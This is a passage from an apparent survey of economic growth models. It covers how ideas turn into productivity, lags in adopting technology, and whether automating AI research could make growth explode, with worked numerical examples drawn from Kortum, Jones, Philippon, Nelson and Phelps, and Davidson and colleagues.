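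The choice of unit is also not completely free. Many growth models represent technology as a ladder on which each rung raises productivity by the same percentage. The number of rungs climbed is then a logarithm of A, not a power of it, and grows only linearly when productivity grows exponentially. Erdil and colleagues suggest using whichever measure eventually grows exponentially when research effort does. This rule is sensible for fitting the equation, but it assumes the pattern that the equation is supposed to explain.

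### Ideas as random draws

The algebra works for any constant σ, but gives no reason why σ should be constant. Kortum (1997) offers one in *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, which set out to explain why American research employment had risen sixfold in four decades while patenting and productivity growth had stayed roughly constant.

*A Model of Research, Patenting, and Productivity Growth* (Kortum 1994) had set out the model earlier. In it, an idea is a way of making one of many products. Its quality is a random draw from a distribution that never changes. Producers use only the best idea found so far for each product, and an idea gets a patent only if it is better than every earlier idea for that product.

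After 99 draws, the chance that the next one is the best so far is 1 in 100, because each of the 100 is equally likely to be the best. After 999 draws, it is 1 in 1,000. The flow of patents is therefore proportional to current research divided by the stock of past draws. If research grows at a steady rate, the stock eventually grows at the same rate and patenting stays constant, whatever distribution the draws come from.

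How much each patent adds depends on the distribution's upper tail, meaning how quickly very good ideas become rare. With a Pareto tail, the chance that a draw exceeds quality q is q^(−θ). If θ is 5, an idea that beats the current best has a 62% chance of beating it by at least 10%, however good the current best is. As the best idea improves, fewer new ideas beat it, but those that do still improve on it by the same percentage on average. The model needs this property for a constant flow of patents to produce constant exponential growth, and Kortum proved that only the Pareto distribution has it.

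If I is the number of draws so far, A grows in proportion to I^(1/θ), so σ is 1/θ. With θ = 5, doubling the number of draws raises A by about 15%, and doubling A takes 32 times as many draws. Each researcher has ideas at a constant rate, which means φ is zero and β is 5. Ideas get harder to find only in the sense that fewer of them are better than the ones already in use.

The theory does not determine the size of σ. Between 1957 and 1989, the number of scientists and engineers in American industrial research grew by 3.6% a year, while TFP grew by 1.3% a year in private business and 2.0% in manufacturing. Kortum calculates that σ is between 0.36 and 0.55 if research caused all of that TFP growth. Statistical studies of how productivity responds to research estimate σ at 0.1 or less, which leaves most productivity growth unexplained. A tenfold rise in the number of draws would raise productivity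 by about 130% if σ is 0.36, but by only 26% if σ is 0.1.

A Pareto tail, which gives a constant σ, can also explain why the production function has its usual shape. Jones (2004), in *The Shape of Production Functions and the Direction of Technical Change*, gives each idea two random numbers, one for how productive it makes labour and one for how productive it makes capital. If both have Pareto tails and the economy uses the best available technique, output is proportional to the product of constant powers of capital, labour and cumulative research. With tail exponents of 10/3 for labour and 5/3 for capital, capital's exponent is a third, as in Solow's equation, and doubling cumulative research raises output by 15%.

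But economists chose the Pareto tail largely because it gives steady growth, and many common distributions have thinner tails. Suppose the chance of exceeding quality q falls exponentially, as e^(−ηq). The best draw then grows with the logarithm of the number of draws, so each doubling adds a constant amount to A instead of a constant percentage. Going from 1,000 draws to 2,000 raises A by about 10%, but going from a million to two million raises it by only about 5%. σ therefore falls as ideas accumulate, and if the number of draws grows at a constant percentage rate, the growth rate of productivity falls towards zero.

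### Ideas as recipes

*Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) shows how thin tails can still produce steady growth. New ideas are often combinations of old ones. Gutenberg's printing press, for example, combined movable type, paper, ink and a wine press. If each ingredient is either in a recipe or out of it, N ingredients make 2^N recipes, so ten ingredients make 1,024 and twenty make more than a million.

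Suppose researchers evaluate all 2^N recipes that can be made from N ingredients, and the quality of a recipe has an exponential tail. The quality of the best recipe then grows with the logarithm of 2^N, which is proportional to N, so productivity grows at the same percentage rate as the number of ingredients. If quality instead follows a normal distribution, which has a thinner tail, productivity grows at half that rate.

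Whether σ is constant now depends on what I measures. σ falls towards zero if I is the number of recipes, but if I is the number of ingredients, it settles at 1 for the exponential tail and a half for the normal. Jones assumes that researchers add ingredients according to the usual equation, with its λ and φ, so the long-run growth rate of productivity is σλn/(1−φ), as in the rescaled model. This helps the case for a single variable, because σ can now be constant without the Pareto distribution. But it isn't constant for every tail. With a lognormal distribution, the growth rate keeps rising. With the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for life spans, productivity rises by constant amounts even when the number of recipes grows this fast.

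Patent counts can be used to compare the two models. In Kortum's model, each successful idea is a proportional improvement, so a constant number a year is enough for constant growth. In the recipe model, each is a small improvement, so the number has to keep growing. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model implies. In 2019 they received 186,000, and the United States granted 390,000 in total. Jones calculates that under Kortum's model, the rise in patents should have raised economic growth eightfold.

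Changes in patent law explain some of the increase, but patenting was already growing in 121 of 129 technology classes between 1950 and 1990, before most of the surge. Academic publications have also grown by 3% to 4% a year since 1970. The number of breakthrough patents, identified by how much their text differs from that of earlier patents and resembles that of later ones, rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, though it barely changed between 1950 and 1980. On balance, the evidence suggests that ideas are small and increasingly numerous, but none of these counts measures ideas well.

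One difficulty with the recipe model is that adding the 101st ingredient creates about 10^30 new recipes, which researchers somehow have to evaluate. Jones replies that they can reject most combinations at a glance, such as the economist George Akerlof's example of "chicken ice cream", much as chess grandmasters sort through enormous numbers of possible moves. This is plausible for choosing which ideas to pursue, but less convincing for drugs or aircraft, where finding out how good an idea is can take years of trials. If testing is the slow part, productivity depends on how much testing people do as well as on how many ingredients they know.

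### Does productivity grow by constant amounts?

If the exponential tail were right and there were no explosion of recipes, productivity would rise by about the same amount each year instead of the same percentage. Philippon (2023) argues in *Additive Growth* that productivity does rise this way. He compares a model with constant yearly increments to one with a constant growth rate, using TFP data for 23 countries from 1890 to 2019 compiled by Bergeaud and colleagues.

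Philippon finds that American TFP, set to 1 in 1947, has risen by about 0.025 a year ever since. That was growth of 2.5% at the start, but only about 1% after 60 years. On this view the United States has had no productivity slowdown, because the growth rate falls as the same yearly gain becomes a smaller share of a larger total.

Philippon tested the additive model against the exponential one by forecasting TFP 10 and 20 years ahead from each point in the data, updating both models' trends as new figures came in. For the United States since 1947, the typical 10-year error was 4.7% of average TFP for the additive model and 6.4% for the exponential one. At 20 years, the errors were 6.9% and 11.2%. He also simulated 5,000 histories in which growth was exponential. The additive model won by 1.5 points or more, about its actual lead at 10 years, in fewer than 2% of them, and in 4% of those with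 a slowdown. The additive model forecast better in all 23 countries.

*Report likelihood ratios*, a 2022 post on the forum LessWrong, pointed out that Philippon had not reported how probable each model made the observed data. A comment in *Discussion on Thomas Philippon's paper on TFP growth* summed up the critique by saying that exponential growth fits better over longer periods, and that the additive model's recent advantage comes more from assumptions about random fluctuations. The 2023 version of Philippon's paper makes the missing comparison, assuming fluctuations of constant absolute size in both models. The results strongly favour additive growth for every country except Ireland, where neither model fits well.

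To cover the centuries since 1550, Philippon needs three breaks in the linear trend, around 1650, 1830 and 1930. The yearly gain rose about fourfold at the second break and ninefold at the third. Some of the ninefold jump may come from the data, which switch from British income per person to American TFP in 1930, although a break also appears in the American series alone. Philippon summarizes growth as linear within a technological era, with a chance of perhaps 1% a year that a new era begins. The yearly gain in a new era is proportional to the level of technology already reached, so growth over many eras is not linear.

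Philippon takes his results to suggest that φ is zero, meaning that past discoveries neither help nor hinder new ones. That would be right if research effort had stayed constant, but by Kortum's figure it rose about sixfold in four decades. TFP takes 40 years to double on Philippon's linear trend. If λ is 1 and the yearly gain didn't change, then 6 × 2^φ = 1, which makes φ about −2.6, close to the −2 that Jones finds. Philippon notes that formal research spending covers only part of innovative activity, but for φ to be zero, total innovative effort would have had to stay flat while formal research grew sixfold.

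Additive growth is therefore compatible with a single variable, and even with the usual estimates of β. It does not determine the shape of the tail of ideas, because a thin tail with steadily growing research would produce a straight line, but so would a Pareto tail if the growth of cumulative research slowed in the right way. The straight line also depends on how productivity is measured. Philippon's TFP multiplies all output, and converting it to the A that multiplies labour gives a line that curves upwards.

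### When one variable is not enough

The derivation requires A to be a function of I alone. This can hold even if σ varies. With an exponential tail, A is a fixed function of the number of draws, so one variable still describes the economy, but β rises with A. A constant β also requires a constant σ.

If σ drifts for reasons unrelated to the stock of ideas, growth in A no longer tracks growth in ideas. Suppose stricter regulation or weaker competition halved the effect of each new idea on productivity. Growth in A would halve even if researchers discovered as much as before, and the β estimated from TFP would rise. Whether σ has drifted is an empirical question. A forecast that extrapolates from the higher β would also be wrong if the drift stopped or reversed.

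One variable can represent both ideas and technology despite a delay between discovery and use, as long as growth is steady. If ideas take 20 years to reach production, the stock of ideas grows at 3% a year, and σ is a third, technology is always about 18% lower than it would be with immediate adoption. It still grows at the same rate, so the model's constant can absorb the gap. After a burst of AI research the gap would widen, and A could not represent both the stock of ideas and the technology in use. If A rose as soon as the ideas were discovered, the model would overstate output, and if A rose only when they were adopted, researchers in the model would be working from an out-of-date stock of knowledge.

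Turning ideas into technology can also require scarce inputs, such as engineers, test sites or new factories. Technology then depends on the supply of these inputs as well as on the stock of ideas. As long as the inputs grow in step with research, a one-variable model can fit the past perfectly and still credit research with what the inputs contributed.

This matters most if AI speeds up research and leaves the other steps as they were. With λ = 1 and β = 3, technology in the long run is proportional to R^(1/3), which is why a thousandfold rise in research effort made it ten times as high in Trammell and Korinek's case. Now suppose that half of this response really came from development work, D, which grew alongside research:

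T ∝ R^(1/6) · D^(1/6)

While R and D grow together, this is identical to R^(1/3), so past data on R and T can't distinguish the two. But if R rises a thousandfold and D stays the same, technology rises only 3.2-fold. If AI speeds up both, the original forecast is right.

### How far the simple model can stretch

An economist who accepts all this could still reply that the simple model works well enough when conditions resemble the past. If research, development and investment keep growing at roughly their historical rates, both versions of the model in the last example give the same forecast. The estimate of λ/β summarises how technology responded when all three grew together, which is what a forecaster needs for many questions about the next decade or two.

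The data also give little help in estimating a more complicated model. Erdil and colleagues found that adding a measure of research effort often doesn't significantly improve a model's fit compared with assuming that effort has no effect. Because even one equation is so hard to estimate, adding a second with guessed parameters could easily make a forecast worse.

This is a good reason to prefer one variable for modest changes, but it doesn't support using one variable to forecast the effects of a huge rise in research effort. Jones makes a similar point in a slide that graphs research productivity against the stock of ideas. The past covers only the first part of the curve. Beyond today, the curve splits into several possible paths, including increasing returns, waves of new general-purpose technologies, and running out of ideas.

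The shape of the tail can matter a lot when the number of draws increases greatly. Suppose σ is 0.2 today. Doubling the number of draws raises technology by 15% if the tail is Pareto and by 14% if it is exponential, a difference that would be almost impossible to detect in TFP data. Multiplying the number of draws by a thousand makes technology 4 times as high with the Pareto tail, but only 2.4 times as high with the exponential one.

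## The case that ideas must first be put to use

A model with a single variable for ideas and technology can account for a steady delay between discovery and use, but not one that changes. Since the 1960s, economists have built models with separate variables for the two and an equation for how ideas are put to use in production. Most were meant to explain the value of education or the course of recessions, but the same equations show what might happen to production after a burst of AI research.

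### Technology in theory and in practice

*Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) starts from American farming. Farmers with more schooling tended to adopt useful innovations earlier. Nelson and Phelps thought this was because the more educated farmers could tell from farm journals and government bulletins which techniques were promising. A farmer who got less out of such reading would be prudent to wait until a friend had tried the technique successfully. So only some farms used knowledge that was available to all of them.

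Nelson and Phelps define the theoretical level of technology as the level that would prevail if every new technique spread instantly. This is the stock of ideas, I, measured in the same unit as technology in use, T, which gets round the problem that ideas have no natural unit. (Their own letters are confusing here, because they write T for the theoretical level and A for the level in practice.)

In the simpler of their two models, today's T equals the I of some years ago, and the lag is shorter when managers are better educated. They found it unreasonable that this lag took no account of how profitable the waiting techniques were. The version they preferred is:

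dT/dt = a(I − T)

Each year, technology in use (*T*) rises by a fraction *a* of the gap between it and the level of ideas (*I*). If *a* is 0.1, *I* is 120 and *T* is 100, *T* rises by 2 that year. Education raises *a*.

If I grows at a steady rate g, T ends up growing at the same rate. Were it to grow more slowly, the gap would widen and speed it up. Setting the growth rate of T, which is a(I − T)/T, equal to g gives:

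T/I = a/(a + g)

The delay is the time since the stock of ideas (I) was at the current level of technology in use (T), and it equals ln(1 + g/a)/g. With a at 0.1 and growth of 2% a year, T is 83% of I and the delay is about 9 years. At 30% growth, T is 25% of I and the delay is about 5 years. Faster discovery shortens the delay because a larger gap makes technology in use grow faster, but T still falls as a share of I. If the delay stayed at nine years, T would be about 7% of I at 30% growth.

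Faster adoption raises the level of technology without changing its long-run growth rate. Doubling the adoption rate a from 0.1 to 0.2 makes the level of technology T 9% higher when ideas grow at 2% a year and 60% higher when they grow at 30%. If there were no new ideas, doubling a would eventually make no difference. Nelson and Phelps concluded that the return to education is higher in an economy whose technology is advancing faster. The same reasoning applies to anything else that speeds adoption, so if AI made discoveries come much faster, putting ideas to use would become much more valuable.

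### After a sudden burst of discovery

Suppose the stock of ideas rises tenfold overnight and then stops growing. With λ = 1 and β = 3, this is the eventual effect of a thousandfold rise in research effort. If T and I both equal 1 before the rise, technology in use follows T = 10 − 9e^(−0.1t). Half the gap closes in about 7 years, when T reaches 5.5, and after 20 years T is 8.8. Growth is fastest at the start and then fades. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, describe the same pattern in innovations that raise productivity growth only until the market is saturated. They contrast these with technologies that keep improving and prompt further inventions, which in this model would keep I rising.

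The equation also implies that T grows by 86% in the first year, which is hard to believe. It would predict the same growth for a country whose technology was a tenth as good as the best available, but no country has ever caught up that fast. Even China grew by about 10% a year in its fastest decades. A lower a could explain the slower growth, since a poor country may have fewer trained managers and engineers, and an a of 0.01 would bring growth down to 9%. Or growth may not rise in proportion to the gap when the gap is very large.

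A small change to the equation has this effect. Nelson and Phelps measure the gap relative to technology in use, so that growth of T = a(I/T − 1). If growth depends instead on the share of ideas still unused, then:

growth of T = a(1 − T/I)

Now T can never grow faster than a, however many ideas are unused. One reason to expect this is that people learn new methods from those who already use them, and at first few people do. Adoption then follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up and slowing again at the end. After the tenfold jump, closing half the gap takes 24 years instead of 7.

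The two equations are almost impossible to tell apart at normal growth rates. At 2% growth, T/I is 0.83 in Nelson and Phelps's version and 0.80 in the capped one, and nobody can measure I accurately enough to detect the difference.

### What adoption costs

Nelson and Phelps treat a as a result of education, but in later work it also depends on spending. Comin and Gertler (2006), in *Medium Term Business Cycles*, extend Romer's model so that a firm must buy the rights to a new design and pay to make it usable before it goes into production. The more the firm spends in a year, the more likely it is to succeed that year, and if it fails it can try again the next. Once one firm succeeds, every producer can use the design.

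Comin and Gertler set the yearly probability at 0.1, which means an average wait of ten years. They based this on studies of how long technologies took to spread, which found median lags of 8.2, 9.8 and 12.5 years, and assumed that the average was close to the median. But their model gives each design the same chance of success every year, so an average wait of ten years implies a median of about seven. Medians of 8 to 12 years therefore point to a yearly probability between about 0.06 and 0.08, and so to somewhat slower adoption than they assumed.

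In their model, 3% of designs also become obsolete each year, whether or not anyone has adopted them. Adopters then have to replace the designs they lose as well as keep up with new ones. If the number of designs grows at 2% a year, about two thirds of the surviving designs are in use at any time, compared with five sixths if nothing became obsolete.

Adoption costs money, and a usable product earns less in a recession, so adoption slows. Suppose ideas keep growing at 2% a year, but a falls from 0.1 to 0.05 for five years. Growth in T immediately drops to 1%, and after the five years technology is about 4% lower than it would have been. In a one-variable model, this would look like ideas becoming harder to find. Anzoategui, Comin and colleagues (2019), in *Endogenous Technology Adoption and R&D as Sources of Business Cycle Persistence*, estimate a model of this type and attribute a significant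 part of the fall in productivity after the Great Recession to weak demand, which slowed the development and adoption of technology.

The effect of spending on the speed of adoption is uncertain. Comin and Gertler assume that a 1% rise in spending raises the adoption rate, a, by 0.9%, so doubling spending would raise a from 0.1 to about 0.19. They base this figure on an estimate they call crude, which comes from a simple regression of the fall in the price of capital goods on what manufacturers spent developing them.

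### Technology inside machines

Some ideas reach production only inside new machines. A more efficient engine doesn't improve the trucks already on the road. In *Long-Run Implications of Investment-Specific Technological Change*, Greenwood, Hercowitz and Krusell (1997) tried to separate improvements of this kind from those that make all existing workers and machines more productive. They calculated that better capital goods accounted for most American growth after the Second World War. Falling prices for capital goods are one sign of such progress. In the data that Comin and Gertler used, the quality-adjusted price of capital goods fell by 2.6% a year relative to consumer prices, though economists dispute how large the adjustment for quality should be.

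If a firm replaces 8% of its machines each year, always with the latest design, the average quality of its machines closes 8% of the gap to that design each year. This is Nelson and Phelps's equation again, with a = 0.08, even though nobody is slow to learn or reluctant to change. To close the gap faster, the firm has to scrap machines early. If its machines are worth one year's output, replacing half of them every year would use half its output.

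The example assumes that new machines work independently of old ones. If a tenth of the machines in a factory become ten times as fast, the average speed of all the machines rises by 90%. Output also rises by 90% if each machine makes a finished product, but on an assembly line it does not rise until the slowest machine improves. This is the weak-links problem from Jones and Tonetti's model, applied to machines of different ages. It is another reason to doubt that T would grow by 86% in the first year after a burst of discovery.

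Productivity might even fall at first. Hornstein and Krusell point out that new machines perform below their potential until people learn to use them. When machines start improving faster, firms put more of their resources into unfamiliar equipment, and measured productivity growth can slow for a while. Neither version of the adoption equation can produce a fall in productivity.

### A backlog of ideas

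Steps other than adoption can also hold technology back. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman 1998), a forerunner of Jones's recipe model, describes people combining old ideas into new ones, much as an agricultural research station crosses plant varieties. The possible combinations soon become too numerous to try, so Weitzman argues that growth is ultimately limited more by the capacity to turn possible ideas into usable ones than by the capacity to think of them. Jones borrows this argument but counts only the ingredients whose recipes researchers have already evaluated, so the backlog of untried combinations is not a separate quantity in his model.

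Suppose a research station can test 5,000 crosses a year. If AI makes its list of promising crosses ten times as long, the station still tests 5,000. It may choose better ones, but the longer list does not by itself get new varieties to farmers faster. In Nelson and Phelps's equation, by contrast, a longer list of unused ideas always speeds up adoption.

A backlog of this kind can cap growth. Suppose the economy spends a constant share of its output on testing and development, and each idea that passes adds the same amount to T. Output is proportional to T, so spending on testing is too, and T grows by a constant percentage each year. More untested ideas cannot raise that percentage. If each tested idea instead raised T by a fixed percentage, the cap would rise as the economy grew.

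The cost of these later steps may be large. The World Economic Forum's *We're not running out of good ideas* (2017) quotes a saying that every dollar of research needs ten dollars of development and a hundred dollars of translation into practice. The saying is not based on measurement, and the statistical evidence on whether conversion has become harder is mixed at best. According to *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an article from the Economic Innovation Group, an American think tank, Teresa Fort and her co-authors found no sign that it has in four decades of data on American firms. But even if conversion has kept up with a steady supply of ideas, it can still be a bottleneck when that supply suddenly increases.

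### Four stages for AI

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, since extended in a newsletter, compares AI to electricity. They expect AI's effects to be as profound, but to take decades. They divide the path from a discovery to its economic effects into four stages. The table is based on slides by Narayanan.

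| Stage | Example | How researchers track it | What limits its speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invention | A large language model | Benchmarks | Researchers crowding into the same approaches |
| Innovation | An AI code editor | Trials of how much a product helps its users | Products that can do a task but not reliably |
| Adoption | People making simple apps with AI | Surveys | Learning and safety |
| Diffusion | Work and services reorganised around AI | Economic statistics | Organisations, laws and norms |

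Invention adds to ideas (I), and the other three stages convert ideas into technology (T). In a legal example from the review journal Jotwell, a company trains a new language model, another company builds a legal research tool on it, and law firms then widely adopt the tool. The first company can train its model in months even if law firms never widely adopt the tool.

Because the stages follow one another, speeding up one of them can save at most the time that stage takes. Suppose it takes two years on average to develop a product, three for people to adopt it, and five for organisations to change how they work. If AI eliminated the development time, eight of the ten years would remain.

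Much of the evidence for slow conversion comes from cases where performance in use fell far short of performance in tests. Epic, a hospital software company, built a sepsis detection tool that looked accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. In *Lab vs. Life*, an analysis of the essay, Steve Newman recalls that DeepMind's AlphaZero needed three hours of training to play chess better than any human ever had, while Waymo, after some 20 years of work on self-driving cars, still could not offer rides in snow. AlphaZero learned by playing against itself, but Waymo had to test each improvement on the road.

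Slow adoption can also hold back discovery. Waymo's engineers needed data from cars in use to improve the next version. Narayanan expects this to become more common as AI systems exhaust what they can learn from the internet and have to learn by doing. In the two-variable model, growth in I would then depend directly on T, as well as indirectly through the research that a richer economy can pay for.

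In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish deployment, which gives people access to a system, from diffusion, which requires them to use it regularly for work that matters. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. AI changes quickly, so these older figures are weak evidence of its present use, but they show that the number of users can be a misleading measure of diffusion.

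The guide also argues that better AI will not remove the barriers to diffusion, because most of them lie outside the technology. American air traffic control, for example, still relies on equipment from the middle of the twentieth century, although the harm from failing to modernise is obvious. This claim is stronger than saying that adoption takes time. In Nelson and Phelps's equation with a fixed value of a, technology grows faster whenever AI widens the gap between ideas and practice. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, growth in T should respond much less to a wider gap, as it does in the capped version.

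### Whether a lag prevents acceleration

With two variables, the feedback loop behind the forecasts of explosive growth becomes:

dI/dt = c·T^λ·I^φ

dT/dt = a(I − T)

Research effort is now proportional to technology in use, because output is, and c is a constant. Dividing by I gives the growth rate of ideas:

growth of I = c·T^λ / I^(1−φ)

If ideas are put to use with no lag, T equals I and the growth rate is c·I^(λ+φ−1). Growth then keeps accelerating if λ + φ > 1. This is equivalent to the familiar condition λ > β, because β = 1 − φ when I and T share a unit.

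A lag makes T smaller than I, so it slows research. But if λ + φ > 1, the lag can't stall the loop, even though T falls further behind I when ideas grow faster. Suppose that growth in ideas never exceeded 30% a year. Starting from 2% growth, T would then always be at least a quarter of I, which is the steady ratio at 30% growth. The growth rate of ideas would therefore be at least c·(1/4)^λ·I^(λ+φ−1). That expression rises without limit as ideas accumulate, so it must eventually pass 30%, which contradicts the assumption. The same argument works for any other ceiling. If λ + φ < 1, growth slows down with or without the lag, since T can never be larger than I.

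The lag can still postpone acceleration considerably. With λ = 1, φ = 0.5 and initial growth of 2%, the one-variable model reaches infinity after 100 years, and the two-variable model with a = 0.1 does so after about 130. Growth in technology in use passes 30% a year after about 121 years instead of 93. The postponement is about three times as long as the initial nine-year delay because the lag slows every round of the feedback loop.

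By contrast, a cap on the percentage growth of T prevents growth from exploding, whatever the values of λ and φ. If T can never grow faster than 10% a year, neither can research effort, and with φ below one the growth rate of ideas approaches λ × 10% divided by 1 − φ. With the same λ and φ, that is 20% a year. Growth speeds up from 2% to almost 10% a year and stays there, so technology still doubles every seven years. The stock of unused ideas keeps growing relative to the ideas used in production.

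The table compares three adoption equations that look similar at today's growth rates. In the last two rows a is 0.1.

| How T follows I | T/I at 2% growth | T/I at 30% growth | Time to close half the gap after a jump in I | Can growth keep accelerating? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed delay of nine years | 0.84 | 0.07 | Nine years, then all of it at once | Yes, if λ + φ > 1 |
| Growth of T = a(I/T − 1) | 0.83 | 0.25 | 7 years | Yes, if λ + φ > 1 |
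| Growth of T = a(1 − T/I) | 0.80 | T cannot grow this fast | 24 years | No |

The form of the adoption equation therefore matters more than the existence of a lag. Adding a ten-year lag to a forecast like Davidson's delays the explosion, whereas a fixed cap on the growth rate of technology in use removes it. To argue against explosive growth, a sceptic has to show that technology in use could not grow much faster even with a huge stock of profitable ideas waiting. The fact that electricity and computers took decades to change the economy is not enough to show this.

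### Adoption speed as a result of technology

The obvious reply is that the speed of adoption also depends on technology. Telephones, computers and better machine tools have all made other inventions easier to use, and an AI system that can design a product could presumably also help a firm install it. In Comin and Gertler's model, adoption depends on spending, which rises with the economy, so the adoption rate would have risen without bound. To keep it at 0.1 in the long run, they added a factor that makes adoption harder as the economy becomes more complex. They had good reason to do this, since they were studying fluctuations around steady growth, but the constant adoption rate is therefore an assumption of their model, not a finding.

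If the cap a rises with technology, even the capped equation allows an explosion. Suppose the cap is 10% a year today and doubles each time T quadruples. With plenty of unused ideas, T would reach infinity in 20 years. The cap rules out acceleration only if it stays constant or eventually stops rising.

Supporters of fast diffusion give several reasons why AI could raise the limit. Newman suggests that AI may adapt itself to a job, whereas firms had to reorganise jobs around earlier technologies. He adds that start-ups, or countries with few rules, may adopt it quickly and outcompete everyone else. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports a similar argument, that very capable systems could solve the problems of their own deployment, under pressure from commercial and military competition. The review finds that current data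 fit both views. People have taken up AI unusually fast, but the effect on the economy as a whole is either slow to arrive or still in its early stages.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that new capabilities now reach people faster. A company can release one to hundreds of millions of people in a day, while a household in the 1990s had to buy a computer and a modem before it could use the internet. They think this has probably made diffusion only slightly faster, because learning new habits and reorganising a firm take as long as ever. In a footnote to the guide, they concede that they are more likely to be wrong about all this if AI systems learn to improve themselves.

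AI seems able to speed up some of the slow steps. Software can write the code that connects a new system to an old one, train the staff who will use it, and simulate a factory before anyone builds it. Other steps take time for reasons that better software cannot easily change, such as following patients for two years to see whether a drug is safe, or getting a law through a legislature. Suppose that conversion takes ten years, and AI speeds up eight of those years of work tenfold but cannot shorten the other two. The total falls to 2.8 years, and a rises from 0.1 to about 0.36. Even infinitely capable AI could not raise it above 0.5, so the capped equation would still limit growth, but the limit would be between 36% and 50% a year, above the 30% that Davidson counts as explosive.

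## The case for several kinds of ideas and technology

Even if firms used every discovery immediately, A would still add together discoveries that do different things. This matters little while the kinds grow in fixed proportion, but that proportion is likely to change if laboratories automate AI research long before anyone automates, say, plant breeding.

### AI that improves AI

Coey objects that Jones and Tonetti's model puts all ideas into one stock, Q, so AI can speed up AI research only by first enriching the whole economy, which then pays for more research. The feedback loop inside an AI laboratory is much shorter, because a better model can do some of the work of building the next one.

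If AI software became ten times as good and nothing else changed, an index of technology that weighted software by its 2% share of the American economy would rise by only 4.7%. In a model with a single technology variable, A, every researcher would be 4.7% better equipped. But in a laboratory whose researchers were all AI systems, research labour would rise tenfold.

Coey suggests tracking several kinds of ideas, each with its own effects on output. A model could then show AI improving explosively while output rose slowly because other parts of production held output back. In a model with a single technology variable, A, explosive improvement in one area is treated as explosive improvement in every area.

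Coey also expects firms to aim their research at the tasks that limit production, because that research is the most profitable. A model with a single stock of ideas cannot represent this. The exponents in the idea production function might change too. AI could make it easier to find and recombine earlier work, which would raise φ, and help scientists avoid wasted effort, which would raise λ. These changes would all raise the forecast, but the evidence so far for the last two is anecdotal, and Coey admits that extensions are far easier to suggest than to build.

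### Software, chips and output

In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model several research sectors, where progress in one makes research in others more productive. This creates a technological feedback loop between the sectors. There is also an economic feedback loop, in which higher output pays for more research. In the model, growth explodes if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to ideas.

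If AI systems do all the research on AI software and the number of chips is fixed, growth accelerates if λ/β is above one, as before, but β now describes software rather than the whole economy. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, estimates this ratio by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. It concludes that software has probably improved faster, which puts the ratio above one. Other estimates run from 0.83 for computer chess to 1.89 for language models. All are far above the one third that Trammell and Korinek took from aggregate data.

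Now add a second technology. Let S be the quality of AI software and H the quality of chips, so that the amount of AI labour is proportional to S·H. AI does all the software research but only a fraction f of the chip research:

growth of S = c₁·(S·H)^λ / S^β₁

growth of H = c₂·(S·H)^(λf) / H^β₂

The constants c₁ and c₂ include the fixed number of human researchers. For S to grow steadily, the top and bottom of its fraction must grow at the same rate, so β₁ times the growth rate of S must equal λ times the combined growth rate of S and H. Software must then account for a share λ/β₁ of the combined growth and, by the same reasoning, chips must account for a share λf/β₂.

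Shares of a total add up to one. If these two fractions add up to more than one, at least one of the technologies is always below the share at which its growth would be steady, so its growth speeds up, and the extra AI labour then speeds up the other. The condition for accelerating growth is:

λ/β₁ + λf/β₂ > 1

The economic loop adds a third term. Suppose each 1% rise in AI labour raises output by y%, and laboratories buy chips in proportion to output. Better AI then pays for more AI, and the condition becomes:

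λ/β₁ + λf/β₂ + y > 1

In this example, λ = 1, β₁ = 1.25 and β₂ = 1/3. The low β₂ means chips have improved quickly for the amount of research done on them.

| What AI does | Software term | Chip term | Output term | Total | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All software research | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 0.80 | Slows |
| Also 5% of chip research | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.95 | Slows |
| Also 10% of production | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.05 | Accelerates |

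The three loops can sustain an explosion together, though none could alone. With more than two technologies, the test uses a matrix instead of a sum. Each entry is the percentage increase in research effort on one technology when another improves by 1%, multiplied by λ and divided by β for the technology being researched. Growth accelerates if the matrix's largest eigenvalue, which measures the ratio of each round of progress to the one before, is greater than one.

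Models that pass the threshold can take very different amounts of time to reach infinity. In the last row of the table, if software and chips together start out improving 2.7-fold a year, the model takes about 68 years. If β₁ were 0.8 instead of 1.25, software alone would take five years from the same starting pace. Davidson and colleagues get a similarly short time in a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress. With software research fully automated and 5% automation in other sectors, their model reaches a singularity within six years. The rest of the economy might therefore need little automation, but this result assumes that software research is already fully automated.

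The worked example also assumes that research tasks substitute for one another fairly well. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5 and people still do 95% of the tasks in chip research, infinite AI labour would raise research effort on chips by only 11%, and the chip loop would soon stop working.

It could keep working if AI took over more tasks each year. At the same elasticity, halving the share of tasks that only people can do quadruples the maximum research effort. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks don't prevent an explosion if automation advances fast enough. So the forecast depends on both the pace of automation and the share of tasks that AI can do today.

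### Better AI and cheaper AI

Software quality combines different kinds of improvement. One kind lets AI do research tasks that only people could do before, and another lets it use less computing for tasks it can already do. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) calls the first capability and the second efficiency, and models them separately.

In Jones's equation, enough mediocre researchers can always replace a brilliant one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe. It also implies that enough copies of a weak AI system can replace a strong one.

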